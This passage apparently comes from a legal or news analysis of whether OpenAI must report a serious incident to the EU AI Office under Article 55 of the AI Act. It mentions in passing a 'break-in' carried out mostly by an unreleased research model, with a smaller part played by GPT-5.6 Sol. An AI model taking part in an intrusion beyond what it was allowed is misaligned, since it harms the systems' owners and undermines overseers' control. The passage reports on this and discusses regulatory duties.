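OpenAI might also have a separate duty under Article 55, which requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. CMS notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release. That probably rules out the research model behind most of the break-in, but not GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use. OpenAI might then have to report only GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller part in the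 incident, and only if that part had caused serious harm.
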